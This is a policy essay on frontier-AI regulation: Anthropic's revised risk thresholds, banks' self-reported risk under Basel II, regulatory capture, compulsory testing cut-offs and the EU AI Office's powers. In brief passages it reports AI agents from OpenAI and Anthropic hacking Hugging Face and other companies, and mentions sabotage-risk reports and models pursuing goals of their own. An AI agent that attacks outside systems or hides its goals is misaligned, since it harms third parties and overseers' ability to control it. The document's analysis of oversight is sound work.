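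Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They point out that the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without them, so the promise had always been weaker than it looked. They also think an honest statement of limits is better than a commitment the company wouldn't keep. But they worry that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will copy the weaker commitment without the new reporting duties that came with it.

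The timing of another change is harder to defend, because Anthropic dropped a threshold and the duty attached to it just as its models were getting close. On 10 February, the company stated that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, the point at which a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, but that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it liked. Reaching the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, Version 3.0 removed AI R&D-4 and kept only a much higher threshold, at which AI would compress two years of progress into one. However, Anthropic had already published a report on sabotage risks from Opus 4.6, and the new policy requires a report on all the company's public models every three to six months.

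Anthropic has revised the higher threshold twice since then. The July version is met only if AI doubles the pace of progress relative to both the pace expected without AI's help and the fastest sustained pace seen before. Suppose a model's effective computing power used to grow ninefold each year, but would now grow only threefold without AI's help. If AI restored ninefold growth, it would have doubled the pace, because two years of threefold growth also multiply computing power by nine. The threshold would still not be met, since progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect a runaway acceleration, and this isn't one. That aim is reasonable, but a government worried about how much AI research people still control might want a much earlier warning.

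Anthropic changed its threshold for new biological weapons on 26 May. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model had met the threshold if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing make weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The new threshold is stricter about the model's ability, which must be enough to substitute for scarce specialists, but it requires only damage comparable to that of COVID-19. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 calls this a clarification. The change is more than a clarification because it altered both parts of the definition.

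Two weeks after the revision, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to gentic.news, it judged that the underlying model had reached the lower biological threshold but not the higher one. Anthropic also acknowledged in the models' system card that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That sounds like the help described in the February version of the higher threshold, but that version also required damage far beyond COVID-19, so outsiders can't tell whether the model would have reached it. The revision probably had little practical effect, because Anthropic added protections for both kinds of weapon anyway. If a law had required a delay at the higher threshold, the revision could have decided whether the model went on sale in June.

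Other developers also revise their risk thresholds. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a category that could trigger safeguards under its framework. It also allowed itself to relax safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided it said so publicly and stayed more protective than the rival.

### What happened when banks measured their own risk

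Banking regulators tried something similar on a larger scale, and economists could measure the result. Under Basel II, an international agreement on bank capital that Germany applied from 2007, a bank could use its own statistical model, once the supervisor had approved it, to estimate each borrower's chance of default. The bank had to hold more capital against riskier loans, so a low estimate saved it money. For a typical €100 million corporate loan, the formula required about €7.4 million of capital if the bank estimated a 1% yearly chance of default, and about €5.6 million if it estimated 0.5%.

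Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied the change in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, a 2016 working paper that the *Journal of Finance* published in 2022. German banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans under its own model and others under the standard rules. The economists compared the two groups using loan-level data from Germany's credit register.

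In the working paper, they found that the banks' models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Loans made under the models defaulted more often than loans under the standard rules, even though the banks held less capital against them. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew about the extra risk and left it out of their reports to the regulator. In the published version, they also found that banks with more to gain from underreporting risk did more of it.

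The financial crisis soon after the reform could have made any model look too optimistic, but it also hit loans under the standard rules, and it doesn't explain the higher interest rates. The study is therefore good evidence that firms understate risk when their own estimates determine what they must do. It is weaker evidence of capture, because it doesn't show how the banks' influence shaped the rule or whether the supervisors who approved the models had adopted the banks' views.

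A developer has the same incentive if crossing a threshold brings expensive duties. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this as a reason for rewriting its policy, because under the old one the company benefited from not declaring that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's behaviour has been more mixed than the German banks'. In May 2025 it activated stronger biological safeguards for Claude Opus 4 without being sure that the model needed them. By its own account, those safeguards came at a reasonable cost, whereas the commitments it softened in 2026 would have been very expensive or impossible to keep alone. A regulator should therefore expect developers to be most reliably cautious when the precautions are inexpensive.

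Shaded risk estimates would be much harder to detect in AI than in banking. If a bank estimates that each of 10,000 borrowers has a 0.5% chance of defaulting within a year, and 100 default instead of the expected 50, the error is obvious by the end of that year. AI catastrophes are too rare for a few years without one to show that a developer's estimate was wrong, so governments would have to repeat the developer's tests.

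Banking regulators eventually limited how far a bank could lower its capital requirement by using its own risk model. Under rules agreed in 2017, a bank's total risk-weighted assets, which determine that requirement, can't fall below 72.5% of the figure under the standard method. An AI regulator could similarly set its own minimum threshold and let developers choose stricter ones.

### Why governments rely on developers' methods

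Developers know better than anyone else how to get a model to show its full ability, and a regulator that ignored them would probably write bad tests. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, even though their incentives differ from the public's. They think regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. They recommend that governments start with broad principles, supervise closely, build up expertise quickly and make the rules more specific over time.

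Fixed rules go out of date. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick biology tests the company can run, so those tests no longer show whether a model is safe or dangerous. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. If a law passed in 2024 had named a particular biology test, it would be useless today. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for licensed evaluators, praises the FRONTIER Act for not writing one testing method into statute. Paskov and colleagues also warn that rigid standards can do harm, and propose that a group of independent researchers keep European standards up to date.

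This defence works better for methods than for thresholds. A virologist at a developer may know how best to test whether a model helps novices, but that doesn't qualify him to decide how much help the public should tolerate. The choice of method can also change a threshold's effect. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's blueprint for federal law, notes that biological and cyber capabilities lack agreed evaluation methods and that CAISI would develop them with the companies it measures. If those companies persuaded CAISI to count only complete, unaided success, a model that took novices nine-tenths of the way would score zero without any change to the threshold.

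Uncertain measurements also favour the developer if it declares a threshold crossed only when it has proof. The gentic.news article argues that this creates a bias towards "not crossed", and suggests intermediate warning levels that would trigger precautions earlier. A legislature could get a similar result by requiring safeguards unless the developer can show that its model is below the threshold.

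### Telling borrowed expertise from capture

Who controls revisions to a threshold matters more than whether the regulator took it from a developer, since the developer's threshold may be a good one. Suppose a developer requires safeguards when 20% of novices succeed with a model's help, and later wants to raise the figure to 40%. If the law only tells the developer to follow its own framework, the company can change its legal duty by editing the document. SB 53 requires the developer to publish a material change and its reasons within 30 days, but doesn't require the state's consent. If the regulator had copied the 20% figure into a rule, the developer would have to argue for 40% in public, and opponents could respond.

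A regulator that borrows expertise can also explain why it accepted one part of a developer's method and rejected another, and it will have run at least some of the tests itself. There is more reason to suspect capture if a regulator accepts each revision without new evidence, especially if the revisions all make release easier and come shortly before a model would have reached the old threshold. Anthropic's record doesn't completely fit that description, since its May revision made one part of the biological threshold stricter, but its removal of AI R&D-4 in February comes close.

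Anthropic concludes in its current policy that third parties should probably decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate. It also writes that its legislative proposal would give government legal authority to block dangerous deployments. A public body could act on these positions by publishing its own threshold for biological risk before the next model arrives, along with the tests it would use and its reasons for departing from the companies' versions.

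## Whether large developers back compulsory testing to burden rivals

Anthropic has asked for a law that could keep its own models off the market. The company may want this because it believes its own warnings, but critics suspect it of trying to raise its rivals' costs.

### How a costly rule can be profitable

Steven Salop and David Scheffman described the strategy in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A company that tries to drive out competitors with low prices loses money first and may never recover it. If it can raise their costs instead, it may profit at once, even if they all stay in business. Competitors with higher costs sell less or charge more, so the company can charge more too. It can raise their costs by lobbying for a regulation that burdens them more than itself.

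A company can gain from a regulation that raises its own costs as well as its rivals', provided the market price rises by more than its own cost per unit does. Suppose a testing law adds 5 cents to a large developer's cost of processing a million words and $1 to a small competitor's. If small competitors cut back and the market price rises by 20 cents, the large developer earns an extra 15 cents on every million words it was already selling. If cheap Chinese models hold the price rise to 2 cents, it loses 3 cents per million words. A developer therefore gains little by burdening a start-up that was too small to affect prices.

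Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) why such regulations find support. Baptists wanted laws against selling alcohol on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers liked the same laws because they closed legal competitors for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban. Yandle's theory fits Rep. Liccardo's remark that large developers and safety advocates already support many of the same measures. But it doesn't settle whether a law is good, since Sunday closing might reduce drinking even if bootleggers profit from it.

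### Fixed costs, exemptions and delays

Some compliance costs barely depend on a company's size. Under Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, covered developers would publish a safety framework, issue a risk report at least every six months, report serious incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. If this cost $20 million a year, it would take 20% of revenue from a developer with $100 million in revenue and 0.04% from one with $50 billion. Fifty employees at Anthropic's $315,000 starting salary for researchers would account for $15.75 million of that cost. The real difference could be larger, because the biggest developers already do most of this work and would pay little extra.

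Flat fines also burden smaller developers more. A 2025 Senate bill that would require federal testing of models above 10²⁶ operations sets fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Thirty days of the minimum fine would take 30% of the smaller developer's yearly revenue and 0.06% of the larger one's. Anthropic proposes tying penalties to global revenue, which would remove that difference.

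Suppose the law exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue and holds each new model for 30 days before release. As in the earlier suppression example, the hold would cost a developer of any size 8.2% of a year's revenue if the sales were lost, or about 0.8% if they were only delayed.

| Rule | $100 million developer | $600 million developer | $50 billion developer |
|---|---|---|---|
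| $20 million compliance cost for everyone | 20% | 3.3% | 0.04% |
| Same cost, smallest developers exempt | None | 3.3% | 0.04% |
| Exemption and 30-day hold, revenue lost | None | 11.6% | 8.3% |
| Exemption and 30-day hold, revenue only delayed | None | 4.1% | 0.8% |

With the exemption and the hold, the largest developer is now worse off than the start-up, but it still does better than the $600 million developer in every row. An exemption protects start-ups but leaves the heaviest burden on companies that have just outgrown it, which may be the ones the largest developers most want to slow down.

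The table overstates what a hold costs, because customers can keep using the old model. It also leaves out a benefit to the leading developer. If a competitor has a better model ready, a 30-day hold gives the leader another 30 days of sales before customers can switch. The leader loses this gain when its own next model is held, so over several releases it benefits only if its competitors' models are held longer than its own.

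### Who makes the charge

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made the best-known accusation in October 2025. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he thought were damaging start-ups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. In August 2026 he objected to an independent body that would test models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicted long queues, an advantage for China and "pure regulatory capture", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

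Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, which invests in start-ups, so he belongs to the group he says these rules would hurt. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* noted that when he first made the charge, he was a special government employee, a status that lets people keep outside business interests. He has since moved to the president's council of science advisers. Both he and Anthropic have an interest in the outcome, which is a reason to check their arguments carefully.

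Vice President JD Vance said more generally at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, officials should ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent. Vance is a former venture capitalist, and the investor Peter Thiel gave $15 million to support his 2022 Senate campaign. But his question is fair and leaves the answer open.

Max von Thun comes from the other side of politics. He directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, so he has a professional reason to look for them. He told Tom's Hardware, in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, that many of the companies' fears are "very genuinely held". But he also thinks the companies are commercially vulnerable because they "don't have huge moats", and he warned against letting them form a "safety cartel". He wants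 public authorities, rather than the companies, to decide what counts as safe, as he thinks the EU's AI Act begins to do. Sacks has the same concern but wants fewer rules.

Dave Karpf makes a version of the capture argument that doesn't depend on harm to start-ups. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei asks the government to require only what Anthropic already does, which gives Anthropic an advantage over other developers. Meta and xAI could easily afford to copy Anthropic's testing, but they could lose more than the cost of testing if their models failed tests that Anthropic's passed. However, any law that penalises unsafe models will favour developers with safer ones, so this advantage alone doesn't show that the law is meant to burden rivals.

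### What Amodei and OpenAI answer

Amodei replied to Sacks in October 2025 by citing Vance's call for AI that benefits people, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025). He also wrote that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers and that hurting them would make no sense. This argument is persuasive for start-ups that build products on Anthropic's models, but it doesn't apply to those that train their own models and would take those customers away.

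His June 2026 essay for Anthropic compares AI models to aircraft, which the government inspects before they carry passengers. In 2023 and 2024, he feared that early laws would create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers, so he supported only transparency rules. He argues that the risks have since become clear enough to justify compulsory testing. He limits the tests to four kinds of risk and asks for protection against political favouritism in decisions to block a model.

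In August he answered the charge about competitors directly, writing that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier developers and help smaller ones, usually by exempting companies below a certain revenue or training budget (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Kahn compares AI rules to food safety rules, which big restaurant chains can follow more easily than small restaurants. San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, so regulation and competition can coexist, but opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model.

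Amodei's November essay goes further, proposing that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve future ones, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He wants the government to be able to block training as well as release. He opposes letting a federal law stop states from setting stricter rules in most areas, and wants developers to remain liable for harm even if they follow the rules, as quoted by the newsletter thezvi. Amodei writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

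OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September 2026, Reuters reported. In 2025 the company had proposed that any federal requirements be entirely voluntary, according to *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025). The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July may explain the change, but by September the company also faced state laws in California, New York and Illinois that a national rule could replace.

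### Who the proposed cut-offs would cover

If the largest developers wanted to burden smaller ones, they would probably favour thresholds low enough to include those companies. Anthropic proposes covering companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The FRONTIER Act's compute threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶. The U.S. House of Representatives' text divides developers above that threshold into two tiers by revenue and AI spending. A large developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past three years. A very large one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending.

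Developers seldom publish how much computing they used to train a model, but outsiders can estimate it if the model's size is public. They multiply the number of parameters active at once by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, then by six. This gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, and 1.8 × 10²⁵ for Nvidia's Nemotron-4. Two Chinese models would fall below even the lower threshold: DeepSeek-V3, which activates only 37 billion parameters at once, at 3.3 × 10²⁴, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, at 3.0 × 10²⁴. The research group Epoch AI estimated about 2 × 10²⁵ for Mistral Large 2, whose French developer didn't publish the number of tokens.

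| Developer | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ | Anthropic's revenue or spending test | FRONTIER Act, large | FRONTIER Act, very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI | Yes | Almost certainly | Meets it | Meets it | Meets it |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia | Nvidia yes, others likely | Not known | Meets it | Meets it | Meets it |
| Alibaba, ByteDance | Likely | Not known | Meets it | Meets it | Probably meets it |
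| Mistral | Yes | No known model | Likely for 2026 | Possibly | Falls short |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai | Not by the 2024–25 models with public figures | No known model | Not known | Not known | Very unlikely |
| Cohere | No known model | No known model | Fell short in 2025 | Possibly | Falls short |

The three money columns don't account for the compute threshold, which a developer must also cross before the rules apply. Mistral's entry uses its chief executive's forecast of more than €1 billion in revenue for 2026. The Chinese open-weight developers have released larger models since the ones in these calculations, and some may now exceed 10²⁵ operations. A model with 50 billion active parameters would reach that level after training on about 33 trillion tokens.

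On these estimates, the FRONTIER Act's strictest duty, to hire a licensed evaluator, would apply almost entirely to the companies that critics accuse of wanting it. Rep. Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, described the bill's target as a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Smaller developers above 10²⁶ would still have to publish a report on each new model, disclose serious incidents and obey emergency orders, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

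Anthropic's cut-off would cover smaller companies, probably including Mistral, and could cover a start-up with almost no sales. Reflection AI, an American company that plans to release open-weight models, raised $2 billion in October 2025. If it spent $1 billion of that in a year and trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP, Anthropic's proposed rules would apply to it. Under the FRONTIER Act, it wouldn't count as large until its revenue passed $50 million. There is a good safety reason for this difference, because a model can be just as dangerous when its developer has little revenue. But Anthropic's version would also subject more of its possible competitors to the rules.

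Sacks focused on this compute threshold in October 2026, when he said that a bill written by Anthropic was circulating in Congress. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that a threshold of 10²⁵ would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

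Sacks is right if the compute threshold is considered alone. If an Nvidia H100 chip costs $2 an hour to rent and runs at 40% of its top speed, a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, and one of 10²⁶ about $140 million. Many start-ups can raise $14 million, and the price will fall. But Anthropic's revenue and spending test, as published in June, would still exempt nearly all of them. So whether the bill Sacks saw would cover most of Silicon Valley depends on whether it kept that test.

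The FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier model counts the computing used in the original training as well as any later fine-tuning. A start-up that adapted somebody else's open-weight model, trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, might therefore count as a frontier developer even though it had spent very little itself. The bill should make clear whether it covers such start-ups.

The official in charge of the FRONTIER Act could raise its compute and financial thresholds but not lower them, and would have to review them at least every two years. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover more companies. Anthropic proposes a yearly review and an eventual switch from computing power to measured capabilities. A capability threshold would suit the law's purpose better, but it could also cover a small developer that had found a cheap way to train a dangerous model. If Anthropic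 or OpenAI later lobbied against raising a threshold that had begun to cover harmless competitors, the charge that they back testing to burden rivals would be much stronger.

### What the companies lobbied for

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on catastrophic risks from AI, applied mainly to models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. According to *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode*, Anthropic asked for changes, got major ones and still didn't endorse the bill, though it told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Newsom vetoed it. The companies' efforts to block or soften the bill are only weak evidence that they don't use regulation to burden competitors, because SB 1047 exempted most of those competitors. The episode suggests that large developers disliked a costly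 rule aimed at them, which is consistent with ordinary self-interest.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the lighter law that California passed in 2025. The law's most extensive requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so they covered Anthropic but not start-ups. But Anthropic already published a safety framework and test results, so the law required little new work from it. In its endorsement, Anthropic called the law's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations an acceptable starting point that might miss some powerful models, and nine months later it proposed 10²⁵. OpenAI didn't endorse the bill. It asked Newsom to treat developers that followed federal or European rules as having met California's.

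OpenAI's lobbyists have backed some of the FRONTIER Act's regulatory provisions, according to Washington Examiner reporting cited in Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. OpenAI would be a very large developer under the bill, so its lobbyists were supporting duties that most of its smaller competitors would escape. In return, it would get one set of rules in place of several state laws. Amuse on X's concern is that a shortage of licensed evaluators could delay developers for months. The shortage would mostly affect very large developers at first, since only they would need a licensed evaluator.

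Brennan and colleagues suspect a different motive. They think companies back weak rules to head off strong ones, and they cite Washington state's law on facial recognition, which passed with Microsoft's support when many campaigners wanted to ban police from using the technology. This motive fits OpenAI better than a wish to burden rivals does, because OpenAI's June blueprint would override state laws. It fits Anthropic less well, since Amodei now wants states to be free to go further.

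Political spending doesn't show the large developers acting together either. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state rules, raised more than $100 million in 2025, including large sums from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation. Brockman gave as an individual, and OpenAI's position has since changed. But large developers would be unlikely to fund opposite sides if they had agreed to use regulation against small ones. Terry (2026) also wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's latest proposals have met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic".

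Anthropic has also imposed limits on itself. It moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. It will also try waiting 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. These steps can't raise competitors' costs because no competitor has to follow them. They may still be good advertising for a company that went public in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to impose.

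If American developers had to wait 90 days and Chinese ones didn't, the Americans could lose much of their lead. Mozilla estimated in September that open-weight models were just over four months behind the best closed American ones, Tom's Hardware reported. The wait could use up nearly three-quarters of that lead, but only if research on the next model stopped completely in the meantime. This part of Amodei's plan would hurt Anthropic in the competition that seems to threaten it most.

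However, Amodei also wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and to cut off Chinese customers' remote access to data centres, which would hurt only the competitors. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that calls to slow down came at a "very suspicious" time, just as Chinese models were undercutting American ones on price, though she also thinks the companies have real safety concerns. Export controls fit the theory of raising rivals' costs far better than compulsory testing does, but Amodei's separate argument for them is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

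His support for giving the government power to block models is harder to explain as an attack on competitors. He repeated it in November, five months after government export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its own best models. But the power he describes would come with a defined procedure and safeguards against favouritism, and Anthropic had neither in June. A developer that has learned officials can stop a release by letter may prefer a testing law with rules and appeals, regardless of how the law affects its rivals.

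### Privacy rules and cigarettes

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) shows how a rule can help large companies that didn't want it. Google, Facebook and other American technology companies had lobbied to weaken it before it took effect in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside suppliers of advertising, analytics and similar tools more than 27,000 websites used. A week after enforcement began, the websites were using 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so market concentration rose by 17%, mostly because Google's and Facebook's relative shares grew.

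The overall change had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely. The study measured how many websites used each supplier, not revenue or prices, so it can't show how much Google and Facebook earned from the change.

A law on AI testing could affect developers through their customers' choices, as happened when websites chose which suppliers to keep. If a hospital prefers a model that the government has tested, a small developer that is exempt from testing may lose the sale. Governments could let exempt developers volunteer for a test at public expense, which would help those developers more than the exemption alone.

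Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported the 2009 Tobacco Control Act, which gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over cigarettes, restricted advertising and required approval for new products. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids also supported it. Philip Morris's main competitors opposed the law and called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because they expected the limits on advertising and new products to preserve Philip Morris's lead. This looks like a clear example of Yandle's theory.

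In *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (2005), Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone studied documents that tobacco companies had released in lawsuits. They found that Philip Morris wanted regulation mainly to repair its reputation, which was hurting its share price and political influence, and to improve its position in court. These motives were selfish, but they were different from wanting to burden competitors.

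The law also didn't give Philip Morris an obvious victory. The company had about half of the American cigarette market when the law passed and about half ten years later, though it might have lost share without the law. The first new products that the FDA cleared, in 2013, were two cigarettes from Lorillard, which had fought the law. So competitors' complaints in 2009 poorly predicted what followed.

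### Why motive and effect need separate proof

Philip Morris campaigned for a rule that produced no clear gain in market share, while Google and Facebook gained from a rule they had tried to weaken. A developer's support for testing therefore doesn't show that testing will hurt its competitors, and later harm to competitors wouldn't show that the developer planned it.

To prove motive, investigators would need internal company records, such as a memo comparing what a cut-off for compulsory testing would cost each competitor. Tobacco companies released their internal records only because courts forced them to. Without such records, the best evidence is what developers ask for when safety conflicts with their competitive advantage. A public offer from Anthropic to pay for smaller developers' testing would be hard to explain as an attack on them, as would support from OpenAI for strict federal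 tests that left state laws in place.

The effects of compulsory testing on competition are easier to measure than developers' motives, and legislators can limit the effects without knowing the motives. After a law passed, economists could compare developers just above and just below a cut-off by how often they released models, what they charged and how much money they raised. With so few companies near each cut-off, a clear result might take years. In the meantime, Congress could phase duties in gradually above the cut-off. In the worked example, if developers paid a fee of 0.04% of revenue and a public fund paid the rest, the developer with $600 million in revenue would pay $240,000 instead of $20 million.

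## Whether compulsion reduces or increases capture

Supporters of compulsory testing expect it to make testers less dependent on developers, who would have a duty to give them access. Critics expect it to make testers more worth capturing, mostly because testers could have the power to delay a release. A law can require access without giving testers the power to delay releases.

### The two arguments

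Under a voluntary agreement, a tester who publishes a harsh report may get the developer's next model late or not at all. To avoid this, the tester softens the report, and the public learns less than it should. If the law requires access, the developer can't withhold the next model because it disliked the last report.

METR and Redwood Research admitted that they weighed future invitations when they wrote about the Hugging Face attack, which shows that testers do feel this pressure. There is less evidence that developers punish testers. Anthropic had a plausible safety reason when it halted evaluations in July 2026, and OpenAI let UK AISI test its next model after an embarrassing report.

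Compulsion would also cover companies that never agree to testing. The *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, from the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, praises developers that cooperated with the government over Mythos but warns that others may not. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a plan from the centre-left think tank Third Way, objects that developers can quit voluntary tests at any time. But a law can't make developers cooperate willingly, and an engineer who must answer a tester's questions can still keep quiet about a strange result that nobody asked about.

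Critics argue first that compulsion gives developers more to gain from influencing a verdict. In the suppression example from the theory section, a buried finding gained the developer almost nothing if the testing body could not delay a release, but as much as $822 million if it could. A company with that much at stake has reason to hire evaluators, lobby their superiors and challenge their decisions in court. It would also have decades to do so, because a permanent body would keep dealing with the same few developers. An evaluator who has worked with the same engineers on many releases may find it awkward to accuse them of hiding something.

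However, journalists and rival companies also pay more attention to a tester who can stop a release. Sexton argues that in the United States a standing government veto is "already the status quo". If so, a statute would move some of the developers' lobbying from the White House to an agency with a set procedure, and the total pressure might not rise much.

Under OpenAI's June blueprint, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release and could recommend safeguards, but couldn't delay or block a release. Developers could no longer threaten to withdraw access, and they would have less reason to corrupt a verdict that couldn't stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology calls the result in practice "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". It warns that disclosure wouldn't prevent a release that CAISI had advised against, and that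 holding a developer liable after a catastrophe wouldn't undo the damage.

### Voluntary and compulsory regimes so far

Before August 2026, the EU AI Office depended on developers to offer access, as British and American testers still do, and it got less access than UK AISI did. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that, as of May, OpenAI had offered the European Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. Anthropic had held four or five meetings with the Commission about Mythos without offering access, although UK AISI had already tested that model. According to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026), Commission officials planned to ask again in San Francisco. In IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, a spokesman promised that the Commission would secure access to Mythos "if needed"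 once its powers took effect.

This episode shows how much freedom developers have to choose their testers under a voluntary system, but not that Anthropic was avoiding a future regulator. UK AISI had spent years building a testing team, while the Commission hadn't yet decided which of its offices would receive OpenAI's model or explained how it would protect the model.

The Commission now has strong powers on paper. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can demand the same access as a developer's own employees, including to the model's weights. It can set minimum speeds for the tests, so that a developer can't hide rare misbehaviour by slowing them down, and can order the developer to switch off logs that would reveal what the testers were doing. When it appoints an outside expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at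 least the previous 12 months. A developer may object to an expert, but the Commission can dismiss the expert on that ground only if the developer proves the objection "manifestly and unequivocally".

The same regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market as an urgent interim measure, before opening formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer broke the law. The critics' argument applies in Europe too, since a developer could lose access to the European market after an adverse finding.

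So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests for information. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published proper summaries of their training data. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but the date of 24 August given by Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, is more likely because Borak (2026) reported them on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

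According to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), by mid-October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other companies. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers such incidents. In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission is also building secure facilities to test models itself, and etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that it is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them.

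None of these accounts describes a completed evaluation, a restriction or a fine. An open letter summarised by Uuk urges the EU to use those stronger powers, and complains that the most demanding duties still depend on developers' own declarations. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers, calls the supervision before August "very cooperative", which could equally describe a captured regulator or a sensible grace period before fines became possible.

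Four months of requests is too little evidence to tell whether compulsion has made European testers more independent than British or American ones. The powers also took effect just after the July incidents, which would have led to closer scrutiny of developers anyway. The EU also differs from Britain and the United States in that most of the developers it oversees are foreign.

The United States could also make voluntary testing permanent. H.R. 9363, in a June text from the House Science Committee (2026), would set up a process for developers to sign voluntary agreements for classified or unclassified tests. This would give the testers a stronger legal basis, but a developer could still refuse to sign.

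### Who pays

A testing body can get its money from taxpayers or from the companies it tests. FedScoop reported that the draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. Sexton wants at least that much. Public money removes the tester's financial dependence on developers, but legislators, whom developers lobby, have to approve it each year.

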